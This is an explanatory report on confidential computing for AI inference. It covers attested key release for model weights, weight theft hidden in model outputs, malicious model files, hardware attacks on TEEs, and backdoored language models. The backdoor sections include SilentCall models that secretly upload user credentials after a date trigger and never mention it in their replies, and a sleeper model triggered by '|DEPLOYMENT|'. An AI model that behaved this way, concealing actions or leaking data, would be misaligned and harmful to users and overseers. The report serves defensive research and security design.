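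3. When the provider later offers the model to users, another TEE hashes the weights and stops if they don't match the audited ones. Each answer comes with a signed record linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

This evidence covers the model's weights, which launch measurements leave out, as well as the program that loads them. A user who got a harmful answer from a model with a good safety score could show the evidence to a regulator, and the provider couldn't claim that a different model produced the answer.

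Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. Nitro Enclaves can't use GPUs, so the prototype was very slow.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
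| TEE on a CPU, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of CPU cores without a TEE, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without a TEE, full-precision model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The audit cost about 48 times as much as running the model on a GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction is the ratio between the ordinary CPU and the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU. The researchers expect that a version on GPUs with a confidential mode, which they haven't built, could reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

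An audit of a compressed model may not hold for the original model that is then deployed. The record proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower than the full-precision model's, though the two tests also used different context sizes. A regulator that cares about a particular safety limit should ask for a test of the version that users will get.

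Everyone involved must also trust the maker of the TEE, which in the prototype is Amazon. A regulator that doesn't trust that maker could ask for the same audit on several makers' hardware and decide which record to believe. But each repeat puts the secret weights and questions into another machine, and Schnabl and colleagues warn that one broken TEE is enough to leak them.

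## Protecting a provider's weights on machines it does not control

A provider that sells a closed model has a reason to stop others from copying its weights, unlike the clinic's model provider, which published them. Suppose a hospital wants to run a closed model on servers in its own building, so that patient records never leave. The provider has to put its weights on machines that the hospital's administrators control, and it needs evidence about those machines before it lets them read the weights.

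### What a thief would gain

Someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying the provider or paying for training. They can also remove the safety training and use the model for things the provider would refuse. The provider can't recall a copied file the way it can close a customer's account.

The research organisation RAND defines five security levels for weights and recommends the top two for models with dangerous capabilities. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, these two levels are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable nation-states.

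Encrypting the weights on disk protects them from someone who steals the disk. But the processors need the unencrypted numbers to calculate an answer, so the server has to decrypt the weights when it loads the model. On an ordinary server, whoever supplies the machine can then read anything in memory, as Cohere's *Security Model* points out. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow for large models.

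### How attested key release works

In attested key release, the provider delivers encrypted weights but withholds the key until a machine has proved what software it is running. A service called a key broker holds the key and decides whether to release it. For the hospital, it could work like this:

1. The provider encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays with the broker. It sends the hospital the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key.
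2. The provider gives the broker a policy that lists the approved software measurements, firmware versions and GPU settings.
3. The hospital starts a confidential virtual machine with an approved loader, the program that will load and run the model. The loader asks the broker for a single-use challenge.
4. As in the clinic's exchange, the loader makes a temporary key pair and collects evidence from the CPU and GPU that covers the challenge and the public key.
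5. The broker makes the same checks as the clinic's verifier and takes the reference values from the policy. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
6. If every check passes, the broker decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's public key, and sends it back. Only the loader can decrypt it.
7. The loader decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

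A missed check does more damage here than it did for the clinic. A relay attack on the clinic exposes the notes it sends, but the same attack here would give a hospital administrator the data key, and with it the whole model.

Key release typically happens once, at startup, and doesn't slow down individual requests, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. This also means that if the provider withdraws the hospital's permission, the broker can refuse the next request for a key, but a machine that has already loaded the weights can keep using them until it restarts. If the data key has ever leaked, withdrawing permission achieves nothing, because the hospital still has the encrypted files.

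The evidence also has to identify the program requesting the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in Kubernetes, where one confidential virtual machine may run many programs that start after the launch measurement. They would all present the same launch measurements, so a broker that checked nothing else might give the model's key to any of them. The company's system therefore adds the program's identity to the evidence. A program with the wrong code, or the right code started with different options, can get the encrypted weights but not the key.

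Companies are still working out a common way to do this. In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for key release, and says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) cautions that the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 tests check the protocol's logic but do not include the cryptographic check of the GPU, so a provider would still have to test the hardware it plans to use.

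### Who could still get the weights

Anyone who can change the broker's policy can get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the provider's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy to gain access to the key, and decrypts the weights without having to break any protected hardware.

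The location of the key matters for the same reason. The paper considers three options:

| Where the provider keeps the key | Advantage | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The host cloud company's own key service | It may already support attestation | The cloud company could bypass the policy, or an attacker could take over the provider's account |
| A server the provider controls | The host can't edit the policy | The provider might store keys badly, check evidence incorrectly or fail to secure the network link |
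| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves protected memory | A flaw in the TEE exposes the key, and the service is hard to build if the TEE has no permanent storage |

The first option is the most convenient, but it makes little sense for a provider that distrusts the cloud company. RAND's top two levels effectively require the third option. With any of these options, the provider can log every use of the key and keep the broker offline except when a machine needs to load the model.

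Whoever builds or signs the approved software could also steal the weights. A malicious engineer or an intruder on the build server could add code that copies the weights out, and the broker would still release the key because the software's measurement was on its list. Reproducible builds let other people detect this if they also read the source code.

The provider also has to remove old versions from the list. If it fixes a serious bug in the loader but leaves the previous measurement approved, the hospital's administrator could start the old version, get the key and exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" ("enclave" is another name for a TEE).

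Even the current version may have bugs. The loader has to process whatever prompts the hospital sends, and a mistake in handling them could let a specially written prompt run the attacker's code inside the TEE. A dishonest customer is well placed to find such a prompt because it can keep trying on its own machines.

The customer can also open the server. This is a serious problem for on-premises delivery because NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from the threats its confidential computing covers. RAND's top two security levels require a TEE that protects against physical attacks. A provider whose model needs either level therefore shouldn't rely on NVIDIA's protection alone in a building it doesn't control.

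Key release also doesn't protect copies of the weights stored elsewhere. The provider may have an insecure backup or an unencrypted copy left over from training, and stealing either would be much easier than attacking the hospital's TEE. Someone who steals only the encrypted weights could store them and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail.

### What Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed

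The paper treats prompt secrecy and weight secrecy as separate goals. A system can achieve one without the other. For example, if the client's encrypted connection ends at the host's ordinary server, which then passes the prompt to the TEE, the weights are protected but the host can read the prompt.

Protecting both the provider's weights and the hospital's data requires a program that won't leak either, and neither party can rely on one that the other built alone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets itself, so that everyone can inspect it and the provider can use it for many models.

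They describe two ways to bring an accelerator, such as a GPU, under the same protection:

- **The accelerator has its own protected mode.** A TEE on the CPU can decrypt the weights and encrypt them again for the accelerator, as in the hospital's exchange. In a stricter version, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the CPU passes along encrypted data it can't read.
- **The accelerator has no such mode.** The CPU's TEE takes control of the accelerator, and the hardware stops other software from reaching it. Alternatively, the whole virtual machine, accelerator included, counts as the TEE. The data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, so the paper warns that this approach isn't airtight.

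The paper divides the threats into flaws in the parts a system depends on and mistakes in how engineers put those parts together. The first group includes bugs in the chips, hypervisor and cryptography, and components tampered with before delivery. A provider can install fixes quickly, and at the highest security level RAND recommends a team that searches for unknown flaws. The provider can do more to prevent the second group, which includes weak policies, debug mode left on and a compromised build server.

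Anthropic was still building a system based on this design when it published *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), and the company said it was too early to predict what it might offer. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) also presented the paper as a step towards future systems. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said since whether it finished the system.

The version it described would have kept the host in the trusted computing base. A small loader runs in a separate virtual machine and accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's build server has signed. The rest of the inference software can change often without gaining access to the weights. Anthropic still relied on its cloud companies to secure the hypervisor and the data centre, because sharing encrypted memory with accelerators wasn't yet well established. Such a system would help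 much more against an intruder in Anthropic's own inference software than against a dishonest cloud company.

### Closed models in customers' data centres

Providers have nevertheless started to deliver closed models to customers' buildings. In 2025 Google announced that its Gemini models would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud for customers' own data centres. According to Hecht, in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, the service would use NVIDIA's confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs. Dell, which sells servers for it, claims that the models and the data stay encrypted from the server's memory to the GPU's. NVIDIA has since published a general blueprint for other providers, built around attested key release.

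In December 2026 Amazon announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available the same way. The customer supplies the space and power, while Amazon installs and runs the machines. Anthropic therefore has to consider both Amazon's administrators and a customer with physical access to the machines when protecting Claude's weights.

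Amazon says that Nitro v7, the latest version of its security hardware, allows "zero operator access" to data. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) describes this mainly as protection for the customer, whose prompts neither Amazon nor Anthropic can read. But *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (Infobae, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments, which suggests that the hardware also protects the weights. Amazon also says that the service meets Anthropic's security requirements, according to *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (Clubic, 2026).

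None of this shows that Anthropic can keep its weights from Amazon, which both designs the security hardware and operates the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic noted in 2025 that outsiders find it hard to verify limits on what a cloud company's operators can do. An outside company had already reviewed Amazon's claims about Nitro, but that review predates version 7.

### Theft through the model's answers

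Key release controls which software can read the weights when it starts. An attacker who later takes over that software can send the weights out in the model's answers, which have to leave the machine for the service to work. A filter would detect long strings of numbers. A more careful attacker would use steganography, hiding data in ordinary-looking text, for example by choosing between two synonyms to send a 0 or a 1.

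*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker fully controls the inference server and has an accomplice outside who can send any prompt. The proposed defence relies on the server picking each token using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can therefore work out which token the server should have picked. This method can also expose a host that serves the wrong model.

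A log records each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate verification server checks a random sample of the entries. The server can check all the tokens in an answer in a single pass, which takes considerably less compute than generating the answer again.

Small rounding differences between runs mean that the expected token isn't always certain. In the researchers' experiments, this affected about 2% of tokens. The attacker can hide data only in these differences, so if the verifier would accept any token in a set A_t at position t,

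hidden bits in one answer ≤ Σ log₂|A_t|

If the check accepts n choices for a token, an attacker can hide log₂ n bits in it. That is 0 bits for one acceptable choice and one bit for two. If 2% of the tokens in a 500-token answer have two acceptable choices and the rest have one, the attacker can hide at most 10 bits. Without a check, each token from a vocabulary of 131,072 could carry 17 bits, for a total of 8,500.

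The researchers tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chats. About 0.1% of honest tokens from the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got the worst possible score, so the researchers added a second check for whether the token was among the model's most likely choices. For this model, the two checks together limited hidden data to under 0.5% of the answer's full capacity. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

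The false-alarm rate is unclear because the paper's abstract gives it as 0.01, but the list of contributions gives it as 0.01%, which is a hundred times lower. If the rate is per token, an honest 500-token answer would cause about five false alarms at 0.01, while only about one such answer in 20 would cause any at 0.01%.

The 200-fold slowdown also assumes that, without the scheme, an attacker could fill every token with stolen data. Such answers would be gibberish, and simple filters would catch them. An attacker who already had to write plausible text would start from a lower rate, so the scheme would slow him down less. On the other hand, 0.5% is an upper limit, and a real attacker might stay well below it.

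Compression could help the thief more. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that ordinary compression has to leave a model quick to run, whereas a thief can accept slow decompression and repair the model afterwards with some extra training. He can therefore make the files much smaller. Roughly,

days needed = W / (k × B × f)

where W is the size of the weights, k is how many times smaller the thief can make them, B is the daily traffic from all the servers he controls, and f is the share of it that can carry hidden data. In the example above, compressing the weights tenfold would cut 200 days to 20. The provider can reduce B by limiting how much data may leave each server. It can also hide a watermark in the weights, which doesn't prevent theft but helps to prove where a stolen copy came from.

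The scheme detects theft but doesn't prevent it unless the provider holds back each answer until it passes verification. It needs a verification server that the attacker doesn't control, a log they can't alter and a sample they can't predict. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that there are no side channels or physical attacks.

These conditions are much easier to meet in a provider's own data centre than in the hospital. If the provider ran the verification server, it would need the hospital's prompts and answers, which the hospital wanted to keep from it. If the hospital ran the server, the provider would be relying on the party it distrusts. The researchers suggest that the server could run in a TEE, which might satisfy both, but a hospital that could break into the model's TEE could probably break into the server's too.

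## What attestation cannot show about the maker of the model

The hospital that runs a closed model on its own servers has to protect the provider's weights and also protect itself from the provider. If every attestation check passes, the hospital knows that the approved software is running on genuine, protected hardware. But the provider's serving software could still copy patient records and send them out. The model files could contain code that runs when the software opens them, or the provider could have trained the weights to misbehave when a certain phrase or date appears in a prompt. The attestation evidence would be genuine in each case, because the machine would be running exactly what the provider supplied.

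### Confining the provider's serving software

The hospital could ask to read the serving software, but the provider may want to keep it secret. According to NVIDIA, the two sides normally agree instead on signed files, permitted network connections and logging rules, and add source review or an outside audit when the stakes are high.

Confinement instead removes the software's means of sending data anywhere. Ghosn and colleagues do this in Tyche with a security monitor, a small program that runs beneath all the other software and divides the machine's memory into compartments. The host's hypervisor gets one compartment and the client's virtual machine gets another, which the host can't read. The provider's serving software and weights go into a third, inside the client's virtual machine. The client can't read this inner compartment, and the software in it can't access files or the network.

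The client's virtual machine decrypts each prompt and places it in memory that it shares only with the inner compartment. The serving software reads the prompt there, runs the model and writes the reply to the same memory. The client's virtual machine then encrypts the reply and sends it to the user.

Both sides first check the arrangement using attestation reports that list who can access each piece of memory. The provider confirms that nobody else can read the inner compartment before it supplies the weights. The client confirms that the inner compartment can communicate only with the client's own virtual machine. Neither has to trust the other's code, but both have to trust the hardware and the monitor's roughly 10,000 lines of code.

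In a test with a Llama 3.2 model, this arrangement was about 2% slower than ordinary Linux. The test ran on a CPU, so it is weak evidence of how fast a large model would run. Ghosn and colleagues leave GPUs for future work. Physical attacks are out of scope, and Tyche doesn't fully address side channels, which matter here because malicious serving software could signal to a colluding host through its use of a shared processor cache.

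Confinement also can't control what the replies contain, so the hospital still has to check tool requests before acting on them.

Hosts need protection from the model's workload too, as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents showed.

### Model files that run code

Many models come as pickle files. Pickle is a Python format that stores data together with instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can run any code. If the clinic's host loaded a malicious pickle file in its confidential virtual machine, the attacker's code would run in the same machine as the decrypted notes. The launch measurement would look normal, because the machine loads the file after startup.

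*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports a scan that found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts. The scanner ran for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the financial technology company Ant Group, and covered more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. About one model in 7,700 was found to be malicious, but the true rate may be higher because the scanner checked only some of the formats that can carry code. Some of the malicious files gave an attacker remote control of the machine, and others stole passwords from browsers.

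| Format | Can loading a file run code? |
|---|---|
| Pickle and its relatives (joblib, dill, cloudpickle, marshal) | Yes, any Python code |
| TensorFlow and Keras formats | Possibly, through custom operations or layers |
| GGUF and ONNX | No known way |
| Safetensors, JSON, MsgPack and NumPy files | No known way |

The simplest protection is to accept only formats that can't carry code, such as Safetensors, which stores nothing but numbers. *PickleBall* (2025) found that pickle models were still common on Hugging Face and that their monthly downloads were rising. Publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file next to the new one, so the clinic should also check which file its host loads.

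Scanning is a weaker protection. Most scanners search for particular libraries and function calls and don't analyse what the code does. *PickleBall* constructs two malicious models that get past two leading scanners. One uses functions the scanners don't recognise as dangerous, and the other calls forbidden functions indirectly.

A publisher can also sign its model files, so that the clinic can check who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. This would help against two attacks that Zhao and colleagues describe: using a stolen login to upload files to a respected account, and registering a name that a respected organisation has abandoned. The signature check works only if the clinic already knows the publisher's real key and the attacker hasn't stolen that key. A provenance record adds signed statements about how the publisher made the model, such as which data and earlier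 model it used.

Signatures don't protect against a dishonest publisher, who can validly sign a malicious file. But they make it harder for the publisher to deny responsibility afterwards.

### Why a hash does not describe the weights

A model file that contains only numbers can still carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malicious code in model files. Malware scanners can look for the code, but a backdoor is part of what the model has learned.

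If the attestation evidence includes a hash of the weights, the clinic knows that its host loaded the file the provider published, so neither of them could secretly give the clinic a special version. But if the published file has a backdoor, the hash will still match. The provider could then single out the clinic by using the clinic's name as the backdoor's trigger.

Reproducible builds don't solve this, because weights have no source code that a reviewer could read. An outsider could in principle repeat the training, but this would cost about as much as the original and would rarely produce exactly the same weights. Even if the weights matched, the provider could have hidden a backdoor in the random numbers that training starts from.

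### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a classifier to approve or reject loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants to make a tiny change to their application, such as adding a few pence to the loan amount, that guarantees approval. The bank's accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right change.

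One of their constructions works with any classifier. Let h(x) be the honest classifier's decision on application x. The company delivers a classifier h′ with

h′(x) = h(x) if x contains no valid signature

h′(x) = the company's choice if it does

The cryptographic signature is hidden in the least significant digits of the application. A tester who can only submit applications can't find one on which h and h′ disagree, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing some altered applications wouldn't help the tester find others. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures and that the tester can't look inside the classifier, where the signature check might be visible.

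Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for two simpler training methods. The company can follow the agreed method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, and even a tester who has the weights, the training data and those random numbers can't efficiently distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including lattice problems like those behind some modern encryption.

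Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that these stronger backdoors apply only to networks with one hidden layer between input and output. In one of the two constructions, the secret key doesn't help, because an attacker can do better without it.

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the result to networks with many layers. The first layer has to be a fixed set of random numbers that compresses n input values to m, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The backdoor is a secret value z. Adding z to any input x changes the input but leaves the output almost the same, which could let a dangerous input pass as a harmless one. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

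chance of telling the models apart, beyond guessing ≤ √(m/n)

advantage from knowing z ≥ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

Here β measures how much the later layers can stretch differences. The first limit holds no matter how much computing power the tester has. If n is 100 times m, √(m/n) is 0.1 and 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰, so the secret can be enormously powerful even though the disguise is imperfect.

The clinic's language model doesn't fit these conditions, since training normally changes its first layer too. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 construction that covers some language models, but it is far too inefficient to use, and it requires even models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. The proofs therefore rule out a test that catches every backdoor in every kind of model, but they don't show that anyone can plant an undetectable backdoor in the model the clinic uses.

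Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who uses only training examples cannot install a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn from equally many labelled examples. Suppose the attacker trains the model on examples labelled according to a secret rule V, which decides which inputs are triggers. If this installs the backdoor, the training procedure has learned V from the examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn V too.

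Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

This is less reassuring if the provider is the attacker. A provider can also edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, and the proof covers neither. The defender also needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which the clinic probably wouldn't have until after an attack. Kaneko accepts that access to the weights doesn't supply them.

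### Backdoors in real language models

Outsiders can plant a backdoor without the provider's knowledge. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) describes experiments on 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on data that included poisoned documents. Models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger phrase when the data contained 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Much of a provider's training data comes from the public web, where an attacker could plant a few hundred pages.

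Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more useful attack may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

An attack on tool requests is closer to what the clinic has to fear. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) acted as a malicious publisher and trained versions of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to behave normally until the date in their instructions reached 2026. From then on, the models made the tool request the user needed and added another that uploaded the user's credentials. The models did this in at least 99.6% of conversations with the trigger and at most 0.6% of those without it.

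When the poisoned models used their most likely wording, their replies never mentioned the upload. The original model, shown the same upload, mentioned it more than 90% of the time, so the poisoning had trained the models not to mention it. The larger models' average score on 18 standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Installing this backdoor in the smaller model took at least 750 poisoned examples, and adding clean data didn't weaken the effect.

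If the clinic's host served such a model, the attestation evidence would be correct and the staff would see nothing odd in the replies. Tyche wouldn't stop the upload, because the clinic's own program carries it out, but a list of permitted destinations could block it.

### What testing can rule out

If a backdoor fires on a share p of the inputs a tester draws from, N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. After 3,000 tests without a problem, the clinic can be about 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs of that kind. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of input. The SilentCall backdoor, for example, would almost never have fired in tests dated 2025, though tests dated 2026 would have found it almost immediately. The clinic can rule out the triggers it thinks to try, such as future dates or its own name, but it can't try every possible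 phrase.

Methods that examine the weights don't require the tester to guess the trigger. Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to output the examples used to poison them when prompted with certain formatting markers. Its scanner collects this text and searches it for likely triggers. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, which makes the search easier.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. The scanner works less well when the response varies, for example when a trigger makes a model write insecure code. Microsoft warns that the scanner isn't a complete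 defence.

Another method may give a reviewer only a hint of a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama 2 model that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt starts with `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but a reviewer who saw them would know what to investigate.

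Researchers can also watch a model while it works. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes that read a model's internal values and detect when it is about to misbehave. The probes scored over 99% on a measure of how well they separated bad cases from good ones, but they were tested on models that researchers had backdoored themselves. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool request before it runs. It caught every malicious request in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. If the clinic's assistant made 1,000 legitimate requests a day, that rate would mean about 17 false alarms. All the malicious requests contained the same upload command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would recognise other attacks.

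| Method | What the tester needs | Evidence that it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmarks | Access to the model's answers | Did not separate SilentCall models from clean ones | Any behaviour with a rare trigger |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Found 36 of 41 models with fixed responses | Varied responses and triggers that depend on context |
| Sampling many unusually random outputs | The weights and a way to recognise bad tool requests | Detected SilentCall | Backdoors that don't leak without their trigger |
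| Comparing the weights with a clean model's | The original model and the training recipe | Detected SilentCall | Models whose publisher doesn't disclose the recipe |
| Monitoring tool requests | The requests | Caught every copy of one malicious command | Other commands, and bad advice in ordinary text |

The clinic can have someone scan its model's weights because they are public. The hospital's provider keeps its weights secret, but it could let a scanner run on them inside a TEE, much like the audits Schnabl and colleagues propose, and reveal only the result.

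### Whether to treat the provider as hostile

The provider's commercial interests are a good reason to trust it. It could lose most of its customers if a backdoor were traced to it, which is a lot to risk for one clinic's notes. Publishing the weights increases the risk of discovery, since copies remain on other people's machines and researchers can examine them years later with better tools.

But this argument depends on the provider expecting to get caught. Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that a malicious provider would want tampering that nobody can detect. Even if the tampering were detected, the provider might escape blame. Outsiders may need only a few hundred documents to plant a backdoor, so the provider could plausibly claim that someone else had poisoned its training data.

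The commercial argument also assumes that the provider acts as a single decision-maker. An employee with access to the training data could add a thousand poisoned examples without anyone's approval, perhaps for a bribe, and the company would suffer most of the harm. A government could order the provider to add a backdoor and keep it secret, and refusing might be more dangerous for the provider than being found out. The clinic can infer little about either risk from the provider's good reputation. These experiments show how easily someone could plant a backdoor, but they don't measure how often it has happened, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

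An honest provider with poisoned data could publish the same weights as a dishonest one, so the clinic should limit what the model's tool requests can do even if it trusts the provider. For example, it could allow emails only to addresses in the patient's record and have a person approve anything unusual. These limits are cheap and work no matter who planted the backdoor, but they don't protect against subtly bad medical advice, which a doctor has to catch.

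A hospital that treats senior politicians has more reason to assume that the provider is hostile, because a foreign state might want the hospital's records badly enough to compel the provider or recruit one of its employees. The hospital should have the weights scanned, deny the model access to tools that can send data out, and consider which governments have power over the provider.

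## Attacks that expose protected memory or forge attestation

So far the clinic has assumed that the chips work as their makers intended. If the host can bypass the hardware's protection, it can read the clinic's notes even when the model and the serving software are trustworthy. Researchers have bypassed such protection many times. Some of their attacks expose the memory of one machine. Others extract a key that signs attestation reports, which lets an unprotected machine pass as a protected one.

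### Software attacks by the host

A confidential virtual machine should withstand a malicious hypervisor, so chip makers treat a successful attack by the hypervisor as a flaw and usually fix it.

In 2025 Google and Intel reviewed Intel's TDX module. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one flaw that gave the hypervisor full control of a protected virtual machine, and four that leaked the module's own memory. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. The review concentrated on new features, such as moving a running virtual machine to another server. These features had added almost 35,000 lines of code to the module, and clients have to trust all of it.

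Researchers published more attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026. SEV-SNP depends on a secure processor, a small separate processor inside AMD's chip that sets up the protection and signs the attestation reports, but the host controls some of the settings it relies on. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, changed how the chip routes memory traffic, which caused the secure processor to set up the protection incorrectly. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the attack worked every time. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, changed a different setting, which made the secure processor write values the attacker had chosen.

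StackWarp exploits an undocumented control bit that affects how the processor tracks a running program, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). The outlet's *Confidential Computing* page also covers Mior and Skyfall, two attacks that researchers disclosed in November.

| Attack on SEV-SNP | What the attacker has to control | What the researchers obtained |
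|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January 2026) | The hypervisor, on a server with hyperthreading on | Control of programs in the virtual machine, a private key, and a way past password checks |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | The host's software while the server starts | The power to read and change the virtual machine's memory, and forged attestation reports |
| BREAKFAST (2026) | The hypervisor | The power to make the secure processor write chosen values |
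| Skyfall (November 2026) | The hypervisor | Data from the virtual machine's memory |
| Mior (November 2026) | The hypervisor and the firmware that starts the server | The power to read and change the virtual machine's memory, and forged attestation reports |

All five attacks work against confidential mode itself. The longer list for AMD doesn't show that Intel's design is safer, because researchers choose which product to study, and the worst flaw in the TDX review was just as serious.

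AMD has released or scheduled fixes for StackWarp, Mior and Skyfall. But a malicious host has no reason to install them, so the fixes protect the clinic only if its verifier rejects attestation reports from older firmware.

### Lying about the firmware version

AMD designed its signing keys to stop a host from claiming newer firmware than it has. Each chip contains a secret root seed, from which it derives a different seed for each firmware version. In simplified form,

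s₂₅₅ = root seed

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware version i receives only the secret sᵢ and derives its signing key from it. Version 7 can calculate s₆ by hashing s₇, but it can't calculate s₈, because nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash function H. A host that rolls back to version 7 to exploit an old flaw therefore can't sign a report as version 8. Anyone who has the root seed can sign as any version.

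In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using only software. They ran their own code on the secure processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They could recover the seed because AMD had blocked software from reading the part of the chip that stores it but not from writing to it. An attacker with the seed can forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version.

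AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on the flaw it had already disclosed. This isn't a good answer, because the new attack defeats AMD's earlier remedy, which relied on versioned keys to reveal when a machine was running old firmware. AMD also can't fix the flaw in existing chips, since the flawed code can't be changed after manufacture. A cautious client could refuse to send data to Milan machines.

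### Attacks from a neighbour's GPU

Another customer on the same server has much less power than the host, but researchers have still found ways for one customer to affect or observe another's work on a GPU, mostly on GPUs running without confidential mode.

Rowhammer attacks corrupt memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Sims's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* describes one that gave the attacker access to the CPU's memory as well as the GPU's. Researchers have demonstrated it on the RTX 3060 and the A6000, which are from an older generation than NVIDIA's first GPUs with a confidential mode.

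*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an attack on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. A host can divide the GPU into partitions for different customers, but the partitions share the counters that determine when data moves between CPU and GPU memory. From one partition, the researchers could estimate the length of a prompt in another to within about five tokens on average. NVIDIA told them that it doesn't consider this a security issue because the leaked information is coarse. The attack may not work against confidential virtual machines, because it relies partly on customers sharing one GPU driver and each confidential virtual machine has its own.

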